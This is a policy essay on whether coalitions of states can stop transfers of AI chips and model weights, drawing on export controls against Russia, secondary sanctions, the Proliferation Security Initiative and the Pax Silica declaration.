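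Suppose the nine careful states improve and stop 99 per cent of shipments. If smugglers choose routes at random, the share that gets through falls to 8.9 per cent. If they know which state is weakest, it stays at 80 per cent. If the tenth state raised its own rate from 20 to 50 per cent instead, these informed smugglers would get only half their shipments through. Real smugglers fall somewhere between the two cases, since a new route takes time to set up and a small port cannot handle thousands of servers unnoticed.

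Seizures also raise prices, because a smuggler must recover the cost of lost shipments from the ones that arrive. If 80 per cent arrive, the smuggler must charge at least 1.25 times the purchase price to break even (1 divided by 0.8). If only 12.5 per cent arrive, the smuggler must charge at least eight times the purchase price.

Whether the tenth state will help depends on what it earns from the trade. Suppose that $500 million worth of servers pass through it each year, and that its dealers, shippers and banks make 8 per cent on them, or $40 million. Suppose too that stopping this traffic would provide security worth $1 billion a year to all states together, and that the tenth state's share is 2 per cent, or $20 million. Helping would leave it $20 million a year worse off, although all states together would gain $960 million. If the smugglers would move to an eleventh state, there would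 be no security gain, and the tenth state would lose the full $40 million by helping.

A coalition can change this calculation with a reward or a threat. If losing access to the coalition's markets and banks would cost the tenth state $400 million a year, the threat outweighs a $20 million loss when its government thinks the chance of punishment is above one in twenty.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent from environmental policy. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes how, once enough countries had joined, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. Anomaly adds that the banned chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, so joining did not cost much.

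### The coalition of 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a group of states led by the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted exports of the parts that Russia needs for its weapons. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study for the Kyiv research centre KSE Institute, list the other members as Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. *Trade Patterns, Products of Concern Identified for Russia Export Controls Evasion*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts the total at 39, which must count EU states separately. The coalition has no treaty, and each member enforces the rules through its own authorities. Singapore is a member, although it does not enforce the unilateral American controls on AI chips.

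The coalition's members worked outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Russia could not veto their list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority List* (2024) contains 50 items that the bureau chose with the EU, Japan and Britain. The top tier is integrated circuits, which Russia largely cannot make and which investigators have found in its missiles and drones. Lower tiers include ball bearings, oscilloscopes and computer-controlled lathes.

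The list uses customs codes instead of the technical thresholds on Wassenaar's lists. A customs officer can compare a code with the shipping declaration without knowing how fast a chip is. But one code covers every processor from the cheapest to the best, so the officer still needs to know who the buyer is. The American government therefore advises exporters to be wary of customers outside the coalition who had never received such goods before the invasion.

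### Where the trade went

Direct sales to Russia from most coalition countries collapsed within weeks. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland had been the biggest sellers. South Korea and Taiwan, both leading chipmakers, kept reporting meaningful exports until early 2023. Russia seems to have stocked up beforehand. Its purchases of top-tier items from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, an earlier edition of the same study (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock 2026).

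Russia then turned to China, whose share of Russia's listed imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. Trade through other intermediaries shifted between countries. Turkish exports of sensitive goods to Russia fell through 2023 and 2024 as the United States blacklisted more of the firms involved, while India's rose. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* calls this "whack-a-mole", but also finds that the total passing through such intermediaries declined. The same shift occurs in the ten-state example when smugglers learn the weak route and the coalition then strengthens it.

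Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's overall imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level, but CSIS finds that these imports largely recovered within a year. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs figures, so the KSE researchers add up what other countries report selling to it, which they acknowledge misses some of the evasion. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of the goods in 2023, reports no product-level figures. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the KSE figures show. But Russia's arms factories needed far more parts than before the war, so even a full recovery could have left them short.

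Some of the leakage came from inside the coalition. Sales of network equipment to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union, especially Kazakhstan, increased after the invasion, and most of the increase came from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. Risinger and colleagues found that the countries most dependent on the Russian market, including the Baltic states, Poland, Finland and Sweden, were generally the slowest to cut ties and the most likely to sell more to Russia's neighbours. These sales were too small to prove large-scale evasion, but the pattern fits Olson's argument. The members with the most trade to lose did least at first, even though several of them border Russia and have the most to fear from it.

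### What Russia pays

In 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for listed goods as China's other customers did. This premium grew as Russia became more dependent on China. Before the war, Russia bought computer-controlled machine tools almost entirely from coalition countries. It now has hardly any alternative to Chinese ones, and pays nearly four times the price other customers pay for them.

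The premium Russia pays over the world price, across all suppliers, is much smaller. It was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that it fell in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because the larger one compares Russia only with other buyers of Chinese goods. Russia also paid China a premium before the war, possibly because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. The researchers make no claim about what caused the increase in the premium paid to China, and their results depend heavily on how they treat outliers.

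The lower figure suggests that most shipments get past the coalition. If seizures were the only reason for a 50 per cent premium, sellers would be losing about a third of their shipments. Since sellers also charge for legal risk and for the buyer's lack of choice, the share they lose is probably smaller. But the higher price still limits what Russia can buy. With a fixed budget, it can buy two-thirds as many parts at a 50 per cent premium and a quarter as many at a 300 per cent premium.

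### Banks, markets and American technology

The United States put most of its pressure on firms and banks outside the coalition, through secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no American connection. In December 2023 President Biden extended the threat to foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order covers conduct entirely outside the United States and can apply to a bank just for serving a customer who deals with the industry. According to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024), a bank that breaks the rule can be put on the sanctions list itself or lose its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American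 banks through which it makes dollar payments.

Threatening a bank's dollar business is a way around free-riding because the bank's government does not have to change its policy. The bank would risk all of that business for a small fee on a payment for electronic parts.

India's sales to Russia fell sharply soon after a reported American warning in 2024. In 2023 India had sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of the electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras in one tier of the list. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. The US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly written to India's banking association in July to warn its members, and by September sales were back to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat. Their explanation is plausible, although sales kept rising for a month after the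 letter, and CSIS finds only a loose match between sanctions and trade flows in general.

The threat is much weaker against China. Blacklisting a large Chinese bank would also disrupt American trade, which makes such banks nearly "unsanctionable", according to an economist in *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, a New York Times analysis reprinted in Deccan Herald. The United States had listed more than 6,000 names over the war, but only five were large financial firms outside Russia. Allchips, a Hong Kong chip dealer, exhibited at a Moscow electronics fair eight months after the United States had blacklisted it, and a sales representative said that it still took payment in dollars. In terms of the ten-state example, Beijing can reasonably put the chance of serious punishment well below one in twenty. It has also used a 2021 rule to instruct Chinese refiners to ignore American sanctions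 on Iranian oil, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

CSIS warns that repeated threats of secondary sanctions give even allies a reason to look for alternatives to the dollar. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, France, Germany and Britain created a payment channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. Few firms were willing to risk their dollar business for Iranian trade, and the channel closed in 2023 after handling only a few transactions. China's payment system, however, now processes more than $100 billion a day.

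The United States can also restrict foreign manufacturers through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. In 2022 it applied similar rules to goods for Russia, and later to dozens of companies elsewhere that supplied Russia. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so a Taiwanese chip sold by a dealer in Hong Kong can fall under American law even if it has never entered the United States.

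The restrictions on chip sales to Russia fit Olson's account of small groups. Only a handful of countries make advanced chips, and they are much easier to organise than the many countries through which smugglers can send chips. The United States also offered to exempt partners from its rule on goods for Russia if they adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced controls within days of the invasion and gained its exemption in March 2022.

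The rule still depends on the seller knowing who the real buyer is, which was also the problem with Megaspeed. Once a dealer has the chips, American officials can do little except blacklist it. According to an undated BIS notice, they had put more than 200 companies in third countries on the Entity List for sending goods on to Russia.

The EU has relied more on restricting access to its own goods. In April 2026 it used its anti-circumvention tool for the first time and banned exports of certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). According to Aris, in *EU targets Kyrgyzstan in first use of new sanctions tool* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of these goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were 800 per cent above pre-war levels, and re-exports to Russia were up 1,200 per cent. The EU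 acted only after repeated requests to the Kyrgyz government had failed. The ban cuts off the goods that Kyrgyz traders profited from, so it works even if their government remains unwilling to help. In the same package the EU took five foreign financial firms off its sanctions list after they promised to stop the conduct that had put them there.

Aris doubts that the EU would restrict trade with China, Turkey or the Gulf states as it has with Kyrgyzstan, which is a small market. In July the EU blacklisted 27 more entities in third countries, 14 of them in China, but blacklisting companies costs Europe much less than restricting trade with the countries where they are based.

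The coalition's leaders have also had other priorities, and a coalition that depends on one large member to threaten the others weakens when that member's attention shifts. Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that Iran replaced Russia as the main target of new American sanctions listings in 2025. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) reports that the war with Iran disrupted energy supplies and so prevented tougher action on Russian energy exports in 2026.

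### Higher costs or faster substitution

Defenders of the controls can reply that they help even if some chips get through. Russia pays more, waits longer and often has to accept worse parts. Critics object that cutting off sales creates a protected market for the adversary's own suppliers, who will eventually make the controls useless. The trade with Russia offers some evidence on this, since Chinese companies had four years to take over a market that their Western competitors had left. The table draws on both editions of the KSE study.

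| Goods | Main suppliers before the invasion | Main suppliers since | Effect on the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static converters, which change electric current | Coalition countries and China, about equally | China, with 95 per cent in 2025 | China replaced nearly all the coalition's sales |
| Parts for radar, transmission and display equipment | China had 39 per cent | China, with 81 per cent in 2025 | Chinese sales fell by more than half in value |
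| Integrated circuits | Mainly the Netherlands | Hong Kong | Monthly sales stayed below the earlier Dutch ones |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Coalition countries | China | Russia's imports rose |
| Bearings and optical parts | China, France, Germany and Britain | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand gained most | Probably little decline |

Substitution was quick for simple electronics and machine tools but slow for chips. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of the processors that reach Russia through Hong Kong are still coalition-made. This is some reason to expect that AI chips, which are far harder to make, will also be slow to replace. But Russia was always a tiny customer, so Chinese chipmakers had little reason to build factories for it. They have more reason to build them for China, which is a much bigger market.

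Chinese chipmakers have made progress under American pressure. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, three years after the foreign-product rule cut it off from Taiwanese factories. The controls probably hastened this progress by shifting Huawei's orders from those factories to SMIC. They cannot be the only cause, since Beijing created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the first of these restrictions.

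Mariani reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect its own industry. Domestic chips evidently still needed protection from Nvidia's, and Chinese officials wanted a domestic industry even when they could buy American chips. If so, lifting the controls would slow China's shift to domestic chips less than critics expect. That shift was still far from complete in 2025, when Huawei's estimated output was less than half the estimated two-year smuggling total.

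The outcome depends largely on chipmaking equipment. Banning chip exports increases demand for Chinese chips, but also banning the machines that make them limits how many China can supply. In January 2023 the United States secured commitments from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to join it in restricting exports. If those countries keep their restrictions, denying chips can gain several years. If one of them defects, China gets both a protected market and the equipment to supply it.

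### Outsiders who can publish weights

A state can undermine the coalition's limits on chips only if it makes chips or is on a smuggling route, but any capable developer outside the coalition can undermine limits on model weights by publishing a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The buyers the coalition wanted to stop then get the model too. In the ten-state example, it would no longer matter whether 12.5 or 80 per cent of copies got through, because one copy would be enough.

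Most of the coalition's methods against Russia would also do little to restrict open-weight models. These models are free to download, so partial denial does not raise their price, and there is no payment for a bank to refuse. The United States tried something like the foreign-product rule for weights in its abandoned January 2025 framework, but only for closed models. A future rule could cover open-weight models and threaten to blacklist anyone who published one, but that threat would face the same problem as threats to Chinese banks.

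The publisher has incentives like the tenth state's. It gains users and attention, while others bear most of the harm that strangers do with the model. Restraint by coalition members then helps only while their models are ahead of the best published one, and in hacking that lead is a matter of months.

Olson's argument about small groups offers a little more hope, because very few developers can afford to train a leading model, and a coalition would need the consent of far fewer states than there are transit routes for chips. Chip controls also give the coalition some influence over who joins that group. But China is already in it, and secondary sanctions have had less effect on China than on any other state.

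## Legitimacy: who may stop a transfer

A state that refuses to help stop a shipment is not always free-riding. It may believe that the states asking for help have no right to decide who gets the goods. China, India and Indonesia have all given reasons of this kind for staying out of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Valencia has made the case against it most fully. The argument has five premises:

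1. A few states choose the targets.
2. They choose selectively, pursuing Iran and North Korea but not India or Pakistan.
3. Outsiders can't examine the evidence or appeal.
4. The practice bypasses the UN Security Council.
5. It stretches the law of the sea.

If all five are true, other governments have good reason to keep their distance.

### Choosing the targets

When Dunne wrote in 2013, PSI's Operational Experts Group had no member from Africa or the Middle East, and only one each from South America and South East Asia. India had objected to this kind of hierarchy early on. In a 2005 cable published by WikiLeaks, American diplomats reported an Indian official's view that India could not accept "discriminatory membership". India would not consider joining PSI until it knew whether the founders would admit it to their core group or abolish the group. The founders abolished the core group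 that year, but the experts' group took its place, and India has still not joined PSI.

Onderco and van Hooft, in *Informalization of Nonproliferation* (2016), ask why countries with strong non-proliferation records hesitated to join the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). They argue that governments weigh the security they gain against their autonomy and influence. A formal institution gives a middle power procedures it can use against a stronger state, while an informal group gives it far fewer.

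A government that receives a request to stop a cargo judges the evidence itself, applies its own law and may refuse. The United States could ask Germany to divert the BBC China but could not order it to. The formal power to stop a transfer therefore stays with the government that receives the request, but in practice the state with the best intelligence decides which cargoes the others hear about.

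The charge that interdiction is selective is harder to answer. Valencia points out that South Korea launched a satellite in 2009 with technology that could in theory deliver a weapon, and drew far less criticism than North Korea did for a similar launch. The United States also made a nuclear deal with India that lets the country import fuel for power stations and save its own uranium for bombs.

Defenders can reply that the law treats these countries differently. North Korea and Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions on both. India and Pakistan never joined, so building nuclear weapons did not violate it. But in 1998, after both tested nuclear weapons, the Council adopted Resolution 1172, which encouraged all states to prevent exports that could help their nuclear and missile programmes. None of the five interdictions that American officials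 described in 2008 involved goods for India or Pakistan. Friendship with Washington evidently matters, as it did when the White House let Yemen keep its Scud missiles.

According to *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Tentative Assessment*, a chapter in a book on non-proliferation law, India objected to a clause in the 2005 protocol on crimes at sea as discriminatory. The clause exempts some nuclear shipments from the new offences, but only if a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is sending, receiving or controlling them.

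### Evidence and appeal

A company may never learn why its cargo plane was refused passage. In 2006 representatives of 65 states met behind closed doors in Warsaw and declared PSI a success, but according to Valencia they published neither detailed evidence nor a list of the countries present. Mistakes happen, as in 1993, when a search of the Chinese ship Yinhe found nothing.

Governments have a reason to keep the evidence secret, because a smuggler who sees it may be able to work out who supplied it. Owners also have some remedies. If a state boards a foreign ship on the high seas and its suspicion proves unfounded, it owes compensation under the law of the sea, unless the ship did something to justify the suspicion. The owner of goods seized in port can usually go to that country's courts.

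Dunne expects PSI's operations to stay secret but thinks secrecy about its own workings is unnecessary, so he proposes an annual report and published agendas. Valencia would go further and create a neutral body, perhaps built on the Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540, to assess intelligence and decide what counts as "good cause" for an interdiction. Valencia himself identifies the main obstacle: the United States does not trust all PSI participants equally with its intelligence. It would be unlikely to trust a UN committee more.

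### Going around the Security Council

In March 2004 the United States and Britain began seeking a resolution authorising states to board ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. China threatened a veto, and Resolution 1540 passed without the provision. Valencia takes the attempt as a tacit admission that PSI needs a UN mandate for boardings on the high seas, but it may show only that Washington wanted more authority than it had. A port state that searches a container under its own customs law does not need the Security Council's permission.

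A panel advising UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended in December 2004 that all states join PSI, and in 2005 Annan applauded PSI's efforts "to fill a gap in our defences". Neither the panel nor Annan could authorise a boarding, but their support weakens the claim that PSI undermines the UN.

The UN Security Council is often blocked. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. Without that team, there would have been no comparable joint reporting on breaches of the Council's own sanctions.

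This argument is unlikely to persuade Beijing, which regards its veto as part of the system. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls for the participation of all countries, democratic decision-making and an end to "unilateralism and double standards". Indonesia has been more flexible. *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI): Revisiting the Indonesian Perspective* (Nurhasya, 2017) cites an Indonesian diplomat who said his country might take part if the UN took control of PSI.

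In *Coalitions of the Willing and International Law* (2018), Rodiles titles the chapter on the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) "Global Security Governance by Posse". A posse is the group of citizens a sheriff calls out to chase an outlaw. The comparison captures PSI's speed and also the main complaint about it, that no one gave the states leading it the authority to police others.

### The law of the sea

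Indonesia's objection was mainly legal. In June 2006 Juwono Sudarsono, then its defence minister, took a question about PSI at a joint press conference with the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Sudarsono recalls on his blog that he replied that Indonesia could not accept the "total package" because it endorsed the interdiction of ships passing through Indonesian waters and on the high seas. Indonesia had helped to establish the rule that an archipelago's waters belong to it, subject to other countries' rights of passage. It could hardly weaken those rights without endangering its own claim to the waters.

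China worried about what PSI might become. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that Zhang Yan, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, shared PSI's aims but said the initiative had not completely excluded interdictions "beyond the framework of current international law".

Seven years later, Su (2012) gave a Chinese perspective in *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea*. Su found that PSI actions had "by and large" respected the authority of flag states, the ban on the use of force and the equality of states, and had not substantially impeded anyone's rights at sea. This is strong evidence against the claim that PSI has broken the law, particularly because China rejects the initiative. It only partly answers Zhang's concern that the text left room for illegal action.

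Perry (2018) concludes that PSI reinforces the freedom of the seas but challenges the right of innocent passage. This seems fair, since PSI confirms the authority of flag states on the high seas, but its participants also promise searches in territorial waters.

The American use of force in 2026 may have revived old fears about American interdictions. In April a US destroyer fired during the interception of the Iranian-flagged cargo ship Touska, and Reuters' *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026) reports that Beijing objected to the "forced interception". The United States was at war with Iran, and the law of war gives navies powers that the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) does not. Governments that already distrusted American interdictions may not care much about this distinction.

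### Legality and acceptance

An action is legal if the law permits it, and accepted if the people and governments it affects regard it as rightful enough to cooperate. An action can be one without being the other. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia "illegal but legitimate" because the Security Council had not authorised it but the commission thought it justified. PSI is closer to the reverse, since its practice is mostly lawful but several important governments will not endorse it.

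Onderco and van Hooft argue that when sceptical states see an informal framework as illegitimate, it becomes less effective in the long run and their distrust of American power grows. The evidence is more mixed. India blocked a North Korean flight in 2008 at American request without endorsing PSI. Indonesia was already coordinating patrols of the Straits of Malacca and Singapore with its neighbours, and Sudarsono writes that its president ordered a study of which PSI provisions it could adopt without compromising its sovereignty. States can reject the coalition and still stop a cargo under their own law, but only where they agree that the cargo is dangerous. Even PSI's opponents mostly agree that weapons of mass destruction are.

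### No rule against owning chips

PSI's founders could rely on existing rules. Their statement cites a 1992 Security Council declaration that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace and security. Most states have also renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by treaty. Libya was violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Germany asked a shipping company to divert the BBC China.

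No treaty prohibits owning AI chips or model weights. A Chinese company that acquires H200s through a dealer in Malaysia may breach American export law, and the dealer may have lied to a supplier, but the company breaks no treaty by owning the chips. Neither does someone who downloads the weights of Kimi K3. A coalition can therefore say that its members do not want a buyer to have the goods, but not that the buyer has promised to do without them.

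Most international statements on AI favour sharing the technology over restricting it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-sponsored resolution that encouraged wider access to AI for developing countries. That December it adopted a resolution, on China's initiative, urging states to lift undue restrictions on developing countries' use of science and technology. These resolutions are not binding, but a government asked to seize a neighbour's servers could cite both as grounds for refusing.

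In return for renouncing nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In 2024 China told the UN Security Council's 1540 Committee that some export controls are necessary but must not come at the expense of peaceful uses. American chip policy has offered most countries no comparable right. The January 2025 framework gave the middle group of countries quotas that Washington could change.

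Without such a norm, a coalition would have to justify interdicting AI transfers on some other ground. The main candidates are national export law, self-defence and a shared definition of dangerous capability.

### Export law beyond the border

Few governments dispute that a state may control exports from its own territory, and China has an export control law too. Governments disagree about whether a state may also apply its law to goods in other countries, which had no say in making it, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

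The Belfer Center's *The Long Arm* examines how American agencies have pursued suppliers of weapons programmes abroad, using undercover operations and lures that bring suspects within reach. It concludes that such enforcement shows commitment but can erode trust and undermine consistent application of shared rules such as Resolution 1540. It recommends that the United States prefer official legal procedures and cooperation with other governments.

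A law passed under foreign pressure can still give officials legitimate authority to stop a transfer. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia did so in 2010, each only after the United States threatened sanctions. In 2025, Malaysia used its law to require permits for American AI chips. A Malaysian officer who stops a crate of these chips now enforces a Malaysian rule, which is much easier to defend than stopping it as a favour to Washington, though whether Malaysia consented freely is a separate question.

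A fair test is whether the United States would accept the same treatment. In October 2025 China announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence, even for sales between other countries. American officials denounced the rules as an attempt to control the world's supply chains, and Beijing suspended them within weeks. The two countries' purposes differ, but China's legal claim is much the same as the one Washington makes about chips.

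National export law therefore gives a state strong grounds to refuse to sell a chip, but weaker grounds to stop its resale abroad. It gives the United States no authority over weights that a Chinese company trained and published in China, unless the United States bases its claim on the chips or software used to train them.

### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and some states also claim a right to act just before one. According to Valencia, a state that interdicted a cargo on this ground would have to show that the cargo posed a specific and imminent threat, and that the need to act was instant and overwhelming and left "no choice of means". John Bolton's argument that self-defence could justify PSI interdictions alarmed other governments because most weapons components on a ship fall far short of that standard.

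AI chips fall even further short. The buyer has to install them, train or run a model, and then use it to attack someone. That takes at least weeks, during which other states can protest, impose sanctions or cut off supplies. Chips also have many other uses, so an attack may never follow.

The argument for self-defence is somewhat stronger for a copied model, because a buyer with enough computing power could use it within hours. If an attacker were about to use one to shut down hospitals, the victim might be entitled to disable the attacker's servers in self-defence. But that would not justify a general right to stop transfers of models, and by then the attacker would already have the weights. Cyber-espionage such as the 2025 campaign against some thirty organisations is not usually regarded as an armed attack.

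### A shared definition of danger

A coalition would have a better claim to stop transfers if its members, and preferably its rivals, agreed on what makes a model or a quantity of chips dangerous. There is some basis for agreement. In March 2026 China's ambassador to the UN named AI, along with gene editing and synthetic biology, among technologies that people could misuse for weapons proliferation, according to China Daily (2026).

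Resolution 1540 might already cover a small share of these transfers. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help to design or produce a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. If a government put the weights of a model trained to design pathogens on its control list, it could argue that other states had a duty to control them too. Those states could answer that the resolution does not oblige them to copy every entry on another country's list.

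A rule about biological weapons would also leave out most of what the United States wants to stop. It restricts chips partly because foreign armed forces could use AI for planning, logistics and intelligence. The American armed forces want AI for the same purposes, so other states will not see those uses as wrongful in themselves. They may join the controls because they are American allies or fear China. Those are reasons to form an alliance, but they don't oblige states outside it to help.

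Any threshold would have to apply to the coalition's own companies. A rule against publishing models that can complete a simulated network attack would be credible only if it bound American developers as well as Moonshot AI. Both sides would also have to trust whoever ran the tests. The assessment of Kimi K3 was serious, but the two institutes behind it belong to the British and American governments. Valencia's neutral body might be easier to create for AI than for smuggling, because testers can measure a published model without secret intelligence.

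### Security and commercial advantage

Critics charge that the United States uses security as cover for protecting its companies. China's commerce ministry similarly warned Washington not to use distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The companies' own warnings about the dangers of their models add to the suspicion. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such warnings might partly be "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a sales technique, in an industry that needs enormous investment.

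The strongest evidence for the charge is the treatment of the H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The fee does not make the chip any less useful to an army, so it cannot justify the sale if the chip is too dangerous to export. If the chip is safe enough to sell, the earlier ban is harder to justify to allies who lost business by supporting it.

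There is also good evidence against the charge. The controls have cost American companies heavily. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 when Washington restricted its H20 chip. The order of June 2026 hit Anthropic, an American company, and if it helped anyone, it helped foreign competitors. Security seems to be a real motive, though officials sometimes compromise it for revenue. That inconsistency may matter as much as a bad motive would to a government deciding whether to seize someone else's servers.

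### Allies on the receiving end

Some objections come from states that support interdiction. France helped to found PSI and was in the most favoured group of countries in the 2025 framework. In June 2026 China's foreign ministry condemned "illicit unilateral sanctions" when a Russian reporter asked about a tanker from Russia that the French navy had just seized with British help. Within days, the American order cut France off from Anthropic's two best models, and the French president protested. France was apparently willing to stop others' transfers but objected to losing its own access without a say in the decision.

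Countries in the middle group had complained earlier. In January 2025 two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the framework restricted chip sales to some EU members, and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. When the Trump administration abandoned the framework that May, the Commerce Department said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

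The November 2026 rule created another list, this one of five countries. Three of them, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, have endorsed PSI, but their cooperation against weapons smuggling did not exempt them. The other two, Indonesia and Brazil, were among the eight countries PSI's supporters most wanted to recruit in 2009. The rule gives Indonesia and Brazil one more reason to see interdiction as something Washington does to them.

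Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw "without regard to alliances". They note that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Users in allied countries who lost access in June had no contractual remedy. The paper recommends that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and pool their computing power regionally. A guarantee could require notice, reasons and a chance to object before a cut-off, which would address much of the French complaint but slow down emergency orders.

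## Pax Silica and proposals for an AI coalition

The United States has already offered its partners a vague version of such a guarantee. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind AI. Pax Silica is a US-led group, launched in December 2025, that aims to secure the supply chains AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Many of its members would be useful in a coalition against chip smuggling, although they did not join Pax Silica for that purpose.

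### Who has joined

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By late 2026, 26 states and the European Union had signed. The other 19 states are Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, eight European states (Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden) and six Latin American ones (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay). The EU began as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Canada, Estonia and Taiwan are observers.

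These members control most of what goes into an advanced AI chip. American companies design the chips, a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan and South Korea supply other equipment and memory. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips, has not signed. The group is weaker along the smuggling routes because Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are not members.

India's membership is the most surprising, since it has refused to endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) for more than twenty years. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) offers a likely explanation. India, Singapore and the Emirates resented being placed in the middle group of the January 2025 framework, which they saw as a plan to keep them a generation behind. Pax Silica has no such ranking, and it offers help with buying American AI products.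 India was evidently more willing to join on these terms than to endorse the PSI, which would ask it to search ships.

### What the members have promised

The declaration is about two pages long and mostly uses noncommittal verbs such as "believe", "encourage" and "seek". In the passage closest to interdiction, the signatories recognise "the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own rules for keeping sensitive technologies out of the wrong hands. No provision lets one member stop a transfer or ask another to stop one. The text doesn't list controlled goods, set out a procedure for passing on warnings or mention cargo inspections. PSI's principles are not binding either, but governments that endorse them say what they will do when they suspect a ship.

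Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) names them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, whose theft or "illicit transfer" could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Chips and model weights would fit this description. The signatories also agreed to protect critical infrastructure, including ports. They want to protect ports from disruption and hostile control, but did not agree to search what passes through them.

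The ten governments plan five working groups, one of which will deal with security and resilience. That group could become something like PSI's Operational Experts Group, where officials compare cases and agree on procedures, but so far the governments have published only its subject. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the pact within days (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

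The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore. The restriction has a reasonable basis in the Megaspeed case, but it also shows how little the new partnership changed Washington's own decisions. CEPA quotes Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, making a similar complaint about the sale of H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee while Washington asks partners to coordinate their export controls: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

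The declaration sets no separate standards for its two Gulf members, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American standards, but BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* connects that promise with a separate project on data centres. Keeping such promises out of the declaration makes some sense, because the United States can attach conditions to a licence for a particular shipment and withhold the next one if the buyer breaks them, which it could not do under a general declaration. But a Gulf state's promise to the United States gives Japan or Britain no right to check whether chips are still where they should be.

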